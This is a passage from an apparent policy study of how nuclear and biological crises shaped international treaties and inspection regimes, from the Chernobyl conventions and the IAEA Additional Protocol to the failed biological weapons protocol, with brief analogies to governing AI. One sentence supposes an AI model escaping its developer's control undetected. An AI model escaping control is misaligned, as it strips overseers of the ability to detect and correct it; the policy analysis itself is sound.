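The response abroad was weaker. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, recommended conventions on notification and mutual assistance, but the governments on the agency's board thought guidelines would be enough. The United States, Sweden and the Netherlands later asked the agency to convene a group to prepare a convention. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of legal essays from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, says that governments saw the value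 of a binding agreement but expected the talks to take time, so they wrote advisory texts first. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. Three Mile Island therefore produced no agreement, which is level 0 on the intrusiveness scale, but the guidelines provided a solution worked out in advance, which Kingdon thought a policy window needs.

The Soviet nuclear industry learned little from the American accident or from its own. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had revealed serious weaknesses in the same type of reactor. In 1983 engineers at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found a fault in the control rods used in these reactors. Fischer writes that the authorities knew of the design defects and did little or nothing about them. The warnings went mainly to officials who had reasons to keep them quiet, and foreign governments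 could not apply pressure over a danger they had not heard of.

### From the explosion to a treaty

The Chernobyl accident began with a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the backup diesel generators started. To keep the reactor going at low power, the operators withdrew most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. The power then surged. When they dropped the rods back in to stop the reaction, the rods' faulty design probably made the surge worse. Two explosions followed within seconds, and the reactor's graphite caught fire.

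The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days. On 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation that had not come from the plant. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet authorities admitted in a few sentences that there had been an accident. They played down the accident for weeks afterwards.

Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, travelled to Moscow in early May and became the first foreigner to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. On 21 May the board decided to have experts draft the two agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states and ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. They worked from IAEA drafts based on the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, and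 reached consensus on both texts just under sixteen weeks after the explosion.

Soviet specialists explained the accident only after that, when they met foreign colleagues in Vienna between 25 and 29 August. They were open about most of the reactor's defects. According to *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), Blix said at the opening that the agency had already drawn up schemes for notification and emergency response. Governments had thus settled the treaty texts before they heard an authoritative account of the cause. For the conventions, they needed to agree only on where the radiation had come from. The account was also incomplete. At first most of the blame fell on the operators, but in 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their report to give more weight to the reactor's design.

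The IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions at a special session on 26 September. Blix later told the United Nations General Assembly that some 60 states had signed them. Each convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, so the notification convention was in force by 27 October and the assistance convention by the following February.

### What the conventions require

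The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety. The government concerned must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Every member must also keep a contact point available at all times.

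The weakness is in deciding when the duty applies. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer writing in the 2006 collection, argues that the convention leaves this judgement to the country that had the accident. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union maintained that the release would not harm other states. Pelzer thinks that even if the convention had been in force, Moscow would probably have stayed silent and been within its rights. He concludes that the convention creates "obligations for the willing only". This may be slightly too harsh, since the text covers any release that "may" cross a border and does not give the accident state the final word, but nobody else has the power to decide either. A government can also opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice when it joins the convention.

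Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident, and would have done so with or without a treaty. The convention's drafters seem to have understood this, because it lets a country without nuclear activities ask the IAEA for help setting up radiation monitoring if it borders a nuclear country that has not joined. A similar duty to report AI accidents would be harder to enforce, because a model that escapes its developer's control leaves no fallout that neighbouring countries could measure.

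The convention has two other large gaps. First, reporting accidents with nuclear weapons or weapons tests is optional. Berthold Moser, another contributor to the collection, attributes this to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector. At the IAEA's special session, Indonesia's delegate recalled having asked repeatedly for the widest possible scope. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states did agree to report all accidents, but only voluntarily. Second, the convention excludes incidents that stop short of a dangerous release, although *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, proposed amending it to include them. A repeat of Three Mile Island would probably not have to be reported, so the convention does little to make near misses known.

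The second agreement, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), imposes even weaker obligations. A country that needs help "may" ask for it, and a country that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and reply. The country asking for help stays in charge of the operation on its territory. The IAEA's working draft would have required states to use their "best endeavours" to provide what was asked. Blix described that as a real obligation which "does not go very far", but the negotiators removed it.

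Neither convention required states to make their reactors safer or open them to foreign inspection. Together they reach level 1, the same as the Moscow–Washington hotline. A draft resolution before the IAEA special session went further, urging states to consider binding safety standards for new and existing plants and calling it desirable for the agency's own specialists to verify compliance. Instead, the conference agreed by consensus that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, published during the August meeting, had already asked whether the agency was "ready or able" to clamp down on countries with unsafe programmes.

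Pelzer defends the conventions as what governments could achieve. Agreement among 62 states in about a month is extremely rare, the Cold War was continuing, and more participants usually means vaguer obligations. This is persuasive as an account of the summer of 1986. It also suggests that the talks went so fast because the negotiators left out most of what could have delayed them. The notification convention has lasted, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an online summary, lists 136 parties.

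### Peer review instead of inspection

States took eight years after Chernobyl to adopt binding rules for the reactors themselves. The IAEA had been publishing safety codes since the 1970s, but its board decided in 1974 that they should be recommendations and confirmed this in the 1980s. Chernobyl strengthened the case for binding rules, and in 1991 the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, called for an international safety regime. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, but its drafters refused to refer to the IAEA's detailed codes, partly because they feared freezing standards that would need to change.

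The preamble of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. The convention covers only civilian power stations on land. Members must have a legal framework and a regulator, and follow general principles on matters such as siting, design and emergency planning. At least every three years, each government reports on how it has carried out these duties, and groups of other members question it at a meeting that all must attend. The convention has no sanctions, and the discussions are confidential. Because states report on themselves, the convention is at level 2.

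Critics have called the arrangement a toothless tiger. Pelzer replies that governments dislike criticism from their peers, and that the review groups include countries without nuclear power, which have little reason to be lenient. He adds that even members of the European Union would not give their common institutions authority over nuclear safety, so a strict worldwide regime was never a realistic option. The reviews became more thorough with experience, and by 2005 every country with a working nuclear power station had joined. But a review that depends on a government's own account can easily miss what the government has overlooked. The review meeting in April 2005 concluded that all the members attending were complying with the convention. Japan had long been a member, and in 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of one of its largest plants.

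After Three Mile Island, the IAEA began sending teams of foreign experts to spend about three weeks examining how a plant was run. The teams came by invitation and could only make recommendations. Fischer counts six requests for such visits in 1986 and eleven missions in 1989, and by the end of 1995 the teams had been to 69 plants in 28 countries.

The companies also organised themselves through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. It adopted INPO's methods, with engineers from one company reviewing another's plant and members sharing reports of what had gone wrong. Reviewers get much the same access as level 3 inspectors, but the arrangement is private and its reports stay confidential. Both INPO and WANO suggest that companies will let competitors inspect their plants when an accident at one would ruin them all, although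 governments and the public learn much less from these reviews.

### Testing the usual explanation

The usual explanation for how quickly states adopted the 1986 conventions is that the harm crossed borders, everyone agreed on the cause, and both Cold War blocs trusted the IAEA. Three Mile Island and the 2011 Fukushima accident offer a test of this explanation.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated level 7, the highest on the international severity scale. In June the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that the agency review the safety of about one in ten plants, chosen at random, over three years. In September member states approved a non-binding action plan that only encouraged them to invite reviews.

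| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination abroad | Negligible | Across much of Europe | Slight |
| Agreement on the source | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes |
| IAEA available to convene talks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty text | None ready | Guidelines ready to convert | Conventions already in force |
| New binding agreements | None | Two in five months, a third in eight years | None |

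The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, so its existence cannot explain why only one led to treaties. It may still have been necessary, because the Soviet Union was already a member and creating a new forum acceptable to both blocs would have taken far longer than a summer. Agreement on the source of the radiation cannot explain the difference either, since it followed all three accidents, and agreement on the deeper cause came too late in 1986 to affect the drafting.

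Harm across borders is the only one of the three usual conditions that separates Chernobyl from the other two accidents, and even then, average radiation doses outside the Soviet Union were low. Fischer cites UN scientists who calculated that the highest average dose in any European region outside the Soviet Union would be 1.2 millisieverts over seventy years. That is half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a single year. But other Europeans could measure the contamination, received conflicting official advice about which foods were safe, and were angry that Moscow had not told them. This was enough to make Soviet reactor safety a domestic political problem in many countries at once.

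Three accidents are too few to show that contamination abroad was decisive, because they also differed in other ways. In 1979 no draft was ready. By 2011 the conventions on notification and assistance already existed, so the need for new ones was less obvious. Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things were going well and gave it more to do after an accident. Fukushima fits this pattern only weakly, since the agency got more work but no new powers.

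More time and a drafted text did not necessarily lead to stronger rules either. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to upgrade old reactors, where reasonably possible, to prevent long-term contamination. Governments had well over a year to consider the proposal, but in February 2015 they settled for a legally non-binding declaration.

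## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the inspection rules of 1997

In 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, inspectors found that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons for years, partly in buildings next to those the IAEA regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's member states approved the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to see places that a state has not declared. This is the clearest case of a shock leading to stronger inspection powers.

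### What inspectors could see before 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of its safeguards to the IAEA, whose board approved a model agreement in 1971. The negotiators assumed that the hardest part of making a bomb was getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors mostly checked that none of a state's declared material was missing.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from an American government laboratory, distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if everything on it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The IAEA had a duty to check both but concentrated almost entirely on correctness. On routine visits, its inspectors went only to "strategic points", places inside declared facilities that the agency had agreed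 with the government beforehand. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments came to regard such requests as confrontational. By early 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, at Romania's request.

Some officials may have assumed that national intelligence services would catch any serious cheating and tell the IAEA where to look. In the year before the war, governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge parts, but none gave the agency evidence about a particular site, although at least one suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have been enough, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

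### Inspections as a condition of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its nuclear-weapons-usable material and everything connected with making it, along with its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and any others that the new UN Special Commission chose. The IAEA led the nuclear inspections and could remove material and destroy equipment. The resolution also called for a plan, within 120 days, for monitoring Iraq in the following years.

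Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, including oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists a later resolution that made Iraq liable for the cost of removing its own weapons. All five permanent members had voted for Resolution 687, and the coalition that had just defeated Iraq still had troops in the country.

These inspections reached level 4 on the intrusiveness scale, and the inspectors' power to destroy what they found went beyond the scale. But fear of an Iraqi bomb was only a small part of why they were imposed. The resolution mentions reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons programme, and the Council did not yet know how large the programme was. The most intrusive inspections therefore came before the nuclear shock. Governments learned how badly safeguards had failed only because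 Iraq had lost a war over something else and could not keep the inspectors out. A secret AI project could pose the same problem, since governments might need inspections to get the warning that was supposed to persuade them to accept inspections.

### What the inspectors found

Iraq had declared three facilities at its Al Tuwaitha research centre: two reactors and a laboratory for making fuel. Elsewhere on the site, scientists had secretly separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium. One of their enrichment methods, electromagnetic isotope separation, uses large magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Iraq was also building or running production plants at undeclared sites around the country, including two for electromagnetic separation, one for centrifuges and one for nuclear weapons.

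Some of this secrecy was legal. A government had to give the IAEA a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could nearly finish a large plant without telling anyone. Three of Iraq's plants were at an advanced stage of construction when the war began. Better inspectors could not have solved this problem, because Iraq was not yet firmly obliged to declare those plants.

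The inspectors succeeded partly because they used new methods. They wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the individual particles they picked up, which can reveal nuclear work even after a clean-up. They also accepted intelligence from governments, which led the second inspection team to hidden enrichment equipment and the sixth to a store of documents about the weapons programme.

Iraq did not have a bomb, and several of its main plants were not yet working. Postwar estimates of how much longer it needed generally ranged from about a year to several years. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make one bomb more quickly, using the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The war interrupted this effort too, and Iraq did not admit to it until 1995. Iraq's programme was therefore a near miss that depended heavily on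 luck. If Saddam Hussein had waited a few years to invade Kuwait, he might have had a nuclear weapon by then.

### Why the reform took six years

Delegates at a 1990 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards but had not formally adopted them (Mayhew, 2023). The discoveries in Iraq gave these ideas much more support. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the US Senate in 1991 that inspections needed "sharper teeth".

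The first changes used powers the agency already had. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". That year it also asked governments to report a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it. In 1993 it set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment. These changes helped, but inspectors still had no routine way to look for secret plants.

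North Korea soon tested the existing powers. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA samples pointed to several operations, and American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea seemed to have disguised. Blix showed the images to the board, whose members were "stunned to silence". He requested a special inspection, but North Korea, which unlike Iraq had not just lost a war, refused, saying that the sites were military. The board demanded access and then reported the refusal to the Security Council, which failed to make North Korea comply. The dispute ended in a deal with the United States that froze the declared plants. It showed that the agency could detect cheating under the old rules but could not compel a government to let it in.

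South Africa, a more encouraging case, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA had already been asking about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and interview people who had worked on the bombs. The IAEA found no sign that any material was missing. The agency learned what it would need in order to check whether a declaration was complete, though only in a country that wanted to convince it.

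In late 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2 to turn the lessons into detailed proposals within two years. It took about twice as long, as a participant said in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American laboratory PNNL. The staff tested sampling methods with volunteer governments, calculated costs and worked out which measures would need a new agreement.

Governments had four main objections:

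- Intrusion. Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force". Brazil pointed out that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become liable to inspection.
- Cost. Spain opposed any large increase in the budget, and developing countries feared that the money would come out of the technical help they received from the agency.
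- Law. Many governments had no legal power to demand the new information from private companies.
- Fairness. The rules would not bind the nuclear powers in the same way. In a two-day debate in June 1996, 28 of the 32 delegations that spoke raised the question of who would have to accept them.

The agency dropped its proposals for questions about industrial and military activities near nuclear sites, reports on equipment with both nuclear and civilian uses, and routine checks on imports. The United States complained in 1996 that five years of study was enough, but most governments wanted a committee to negotiate the text. That committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved its text in May. Formal negotiations took only about nine months because specialists had spent the previous five years doing what Kingdon called softening.

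Iraq was unable to obstruct the reform after its defeat, and North Korea kept attention on the problem when interest might otherwise have faded. Rosenthal and colleagues also call American leadership "essential". The US Department of Energy funded their history, which makes this a convenient conclusion, but there is evidence for it. Oliver Meier, a researcher they cite, reports that Germany tried to slow the reform until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. The nuclear powers also made concessions to make the reform fairer. The United States agreed to accept all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Even so, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that pushed hardest had relatively little to lose from inspections at home.

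### What the protocol changed

Most of the new powers correspond to a method that Iraq had used to hide its work.

| Gap in the old rules | How Iraq used it | The new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors saw only agreed points in declared buildings | Secret laboratories elsewhere at Al Tuwaitha | Access to every building on a declared site |
| No routine access to other places | Production plants around the country | Access to other locations to settle a question |
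| Governments did not report uranium at its earliest stages | More than 100 tons of ore concentrate produced at Al Qaim | Reports on nuclear material from mine to waste |
| Work without nuclear material went unreported | Making magnets and centrifuge parts | Reports on research and on making certain equipment |
| Exporters did not report nuclear equipment | Imported power supplies and centrifuge parts | Reports on exports of listed equipment |

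Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Two hours is enough for some visits within a declared site. Inspectors may take environmental samples at these locations, which makes it harder for a state to remove the evidence before they arrive.

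This is level 4, since the agency rather than the government chooses the location. But inspectors need a question about the state's declaration, or an inconsistency in it, to justify a visit, and a government that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location or some other way of settling the matter. Governments may also protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see. Under the U.S. Code, inspections in the United States may not cover research, pricing or personnel data unless the protocol requires it. If an AI agreement had a similar exception for research data, inspectors might be unable to see how a company trained its models.

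The protocol would work well for AI only if inspectors had something comparable to a uranium particle to look for. Inspecting only the data centres on a government's list (level 3) would have the same weakness as the visits to Al Tuwaitha. Inspecting unlisted buildings would help only if inspectors could use intelligence or some physical trace to choose which ones to visit.

### Compulsion and consent

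Resolution 687 and the Additional Protocol both reached level 4. Under the resolution, the Council imposed inspections on one defeated country within weeks of the war's end, whereas the protocol came six years later and applies only to states that choose to join. The text negotiators drafted for a later review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, calls joining "the sovereign decision of any State".

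The compulsory inspections were the more powerful of the two while they lasted. They uncovered and dismantled a programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. But they depended on a united Security Council and on American willingness to use force, and both became less reliable during the 1990s. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and uncertainty about what remained helped to justify the invasion of 2003.

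The voluntary protocol has spread slowly but lasted. Australia's took effect in December 1997, and by March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted one. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the IAEA's board that 140 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA counted 138 such states as of June 2025, plus six with more limited safeguards agreements. After a state joins, the agency must evaluate the whole country before it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

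Some of the countries where inspectors would be most useful have no Additional Protocol in force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Algeria had signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force, and Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). North Korea has not admitted inspectors since 2009.

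Even the United States, the protocol's main sponsor, no longer always insists on it. In November 2026 a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, described a planned agreement under which the United States would supply nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia, which has not signed the protocol. The inspection terms allow visits at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the terms "very satisfactory". He was running for UN secretary-general at the time and needed the United States not to object. If Saudi Arabia built a secret plant elsewhere, inspectors would face much the same problem under these terms as they did in Iraq before 1991.

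## The attacks of 2001, the anthrax letters and the missing biological inspectors

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. A week later somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and then to two senators, and five people died. These were real attacks rather than near misses, but they also served as a warning by convincing many governments that terrorists might use biological or nuclear weapons next. Probably no other shock since 1945 has led to binding rules for so many countries so quickly. Yet in the same year, governments abandoned a plan to send inspectors into biological laboratories.

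### New laws for every country

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to give orders that every member state must obey, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Council had mostly used this power against particular countries, such as Iraq in 1991, but Resolution 1373 required all states to change their own laws and set no end date. They had to stop the financing of terrorism, make it a crime to collect money for it, freeze terrorists' assets, deny terrorists shelter and tighten border controls.

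The Council could move this fast partly because much of the text already existed. The rules on money came largely from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which only four states had joined by the day of the attacks. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a solution can exist before the problem that gets it adopted.

The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The Council set up a committee to monitor the results and asked every state to report within 90 days. All 191 member states eventually sent a first report. Since 2005, UN experts have visited countries to see how the rules work in practice, but only with the host's consent. The resolution is therefore at level 2 on the intrusiveness scale, where states report on themselves.

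Resolution 1373 changed national laws. By 2012 Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws since the attacks. The number of attacks this prevented is much harder to estimate. The resolution didn't define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition, and some used the new laws against journalists and political opponents.

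Resolution 1540 applied the same method to weapons. President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003. The following month, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. Khan's customers were governments, but his network relied on private traders and workshops in several countries, some of which had weak export laws. The scandal gave the Council a vivid example of the problem after Bush had made the proposal.

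Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how the five permanent members debated an American draft for months before opening the discussion to the ten elected members. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also pass and enforce laws against non-state actors' attempts to get these weapons, and control the relevant materials within its borders.

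Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this was quicker than making a treaty, but that the result would depend largely on the monitoring committee and the states supporting it. The Council set up the committee for up to two years and has since extended its mandate to 2032. About 185 states have sent at least one report. In its reviews, the committee still finds gaps, especially in the security of biological materials. Many poorer countries lack the staff to write and enforce export controls, and a country with no weapons-related industry may see little reason to try.

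Both resolutions show that a frightened Security Council can bind all states within weeks or months. Some governments complained in 2004 that fifteen countries were legislating for everybody else. But they could accept the content fairly easily because it increased their power over people on their own territory and gave outsiders no right to inspect anything.

### The plan for biological inspections

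The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining.

In the early 1990s, governments reconsidered whether the biological convention should have inspectors, prompted by revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and by a new chemical weapons treaty that had them. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought nobody could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but believed that more openness could still deter cheating (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). In 1994 the convention's members created a negotiating body, the Ad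 Hoc Group. It met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

By the spring of 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page text full of disputed passages, and their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned it into a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared the compromise with what the convention already offered.

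| | Convention alone | With the draft protocol | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about laboratories and plants | Voluntary reports, often missing | Compulsory declarations | 2 |
| Checks on that information | None | Visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and visits to settle doubts | 3 |
| Suspicion about a particular site | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Investigation of the site | 4 |
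| Suspected use of a weapon | UN investigation, if the state concerned invites it | Investigation on the ground | 4 |

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text, even with changes.

### The American objections and the replies

In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that inspectors would be unlikely to find anything. He considered the chemical weapons treaty a poor model, because the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive and economics limits their manufacture to a few recognisable plants, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites were potentially relevant, and the list kept changing. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections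 physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

The protocol would have required declarations from only some of these sites and random visits to only some of the declared ones. Since the visits would follow the distribution of the biotechnology industry, most would take place in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and did not think it would deter anyone.

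Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had never meant to list every laboratory, only the most relevant ones. Surveys put the number of these at 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. The United States had itself argued successfully for fewer biodefence and production sites on the list, which undermined its complaint that the list was incomplete. No inspection system provides complete information, they added, and the sensible comparison was with the convention alone, under which governments had to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates.

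This answers the complaint about numbers well, but the worry about hidden work less well. A government planning to cheat would presumably use a site that was not on the list, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme. The inspectors would then need the protocol's investigations, which Pearson and colleagues themselves expected to be highly political and extremely rare. The Pentagon had recently shown how easy concealment could be. In a secret project called Bacchus, a small team built a working plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, and its purchases attracted no attention. The plant could have produced anthrax, though the team made only harmless bacteria.

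The other American objection was that the protocol could expose secrets. A visitor to a drug factory might work out its capacity, and from that its expected market and profits, or learn how the company arranged its equipment. If the company kept anything from view, as the protocol allowed, a competitor or a hostile government could claim that it was hiding weapons work. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme, and detailed declarations could show an enemy where its defences were weak. Zaidi and Dafoe found much the same trade-off between transparency and security in the nuclear talks of 1946.

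Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the declarations required no confidential commercial information, and that the text contained safeguards for visits. But American officials also had secret government projects to protect. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed several of these, including Bacchus and a CIA effort to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government insisted that all were defensive and legal, but other countries could reasonably wonder whether it would have accepted the same explanation from Iran.

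The main disagreement was over whether a weak inspection system is better than none. Mahley thought it would do little to deter a country determined to cheat, while doing real harm to honest ones. The former ambassador James Leonard told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the United States safer, according to USINFO's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). The American government had once been closer to Leonard's view, and in 1994 it had proposed compulsory rules with short-notice inspections.

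Ward, who later became American ambassador to the chemical weapons inspectorate, argues that the talks would have failed even without American opposition. Russia wanted to bar evidence from defectors and to define permitted quantities of dangerous agents, which could have given legal cover to an illicit programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to dismantle Western controls on exports of biological equipment. The group worked by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a text that omitted its demands.

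Pearson and colleagues, however, report that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. Supporting a basis for a decision is easier than accepting the result, so Ward could still be right. But because the United States refused, Russia and Iran never had to choose between accepting the compromise and being blamed for rejecting it.

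### The anthrax letters and the December conference

Eight weeks after Mahley's speech, the anthrax letters began to arrive. They infected at least 22 people, including postal workers who had only handled the mail, and closed a Senate office building for three months. This seemed to be the kind of shock that could rescue an inspection treaty, if any could. It involved a biological weapon and hit the government that had just rejected the treaty, and a review conference was due to start in Geneva on 19 November.

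The United States did not soften its position. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who led the delegation, offered voluntary measures, such as national laws against biological weapons and better laboratory security. Then, on 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. Bolton told reporters that the last day is "when you negotiate", according to the Arms Control Association, while a European official said the proposal came "out of the blue".

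Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush* describes the shock and anger in the room. Tóth suspended the conference for a year to stop it from failing completely. When it resumed in November 2002, members agreed to meet annually but, for the first time at such a conference, adopted no final declaration. The Arms Control Association reported that they left the negotiating mandate formally unchanged. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001.

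The letters failed to help partly because they didn't clearly support the case for inspecting states. During the conference nobody knew who had sent them. In 2008 the FBI announced that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked at a laboratory that the protocol would probably have required the United States to declare. But occasional visits by foreign inspectors would have been very unlikely to catch one scientist removing a few grams of powder.

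The letters were therefore stronger evidence for checking laboratory staff than for checking governments, which fit the proposals Bolton had brought. A similar problem could arise with AI. If a lone employee used a company's model to cause a near-catastrophe, governments might tighten security inside companies but see no reason to inspect one another.

### Three misdirected responses

The most damaging response was the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Iraq had no part in the September attacks or the anthrax letters, but the Bush administration argued that it had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made this case to the Security Council in February 2003, holding up a small vial as he reminded members how little anthrax had been needed to shut down the Senate.

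The war went ahead even though inspectors were back in Iraq. The Security Council had unanimously demanded their return in November 2002, with access to any site (level 4). Hans Blix now led the UN inspectors searching for biological and chemical weapons, who carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no active weapons programmes. The IAEA reported in early March 2003 that it had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix asked for a few more months, but the invasion began on 20 March. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By the end of 2011 the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths.

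The discoveries of 1991 made the inspectors' findings less persuasive in 2003. Iraq had fooled them once, so officials could treat a clean report as evidence of better concealment. The attacks had also changed how much proof some officials wanted. The journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney thought even a one per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. This resembles the reasoning behind preventive governance, in which a small chance of an enormous disaster justifies costly action. Its application to Iraq was flawed because it left out the chance that the action itself would be a disaster. Inspections could do little to prevent a war once the US government had decided that no result would reassure it.

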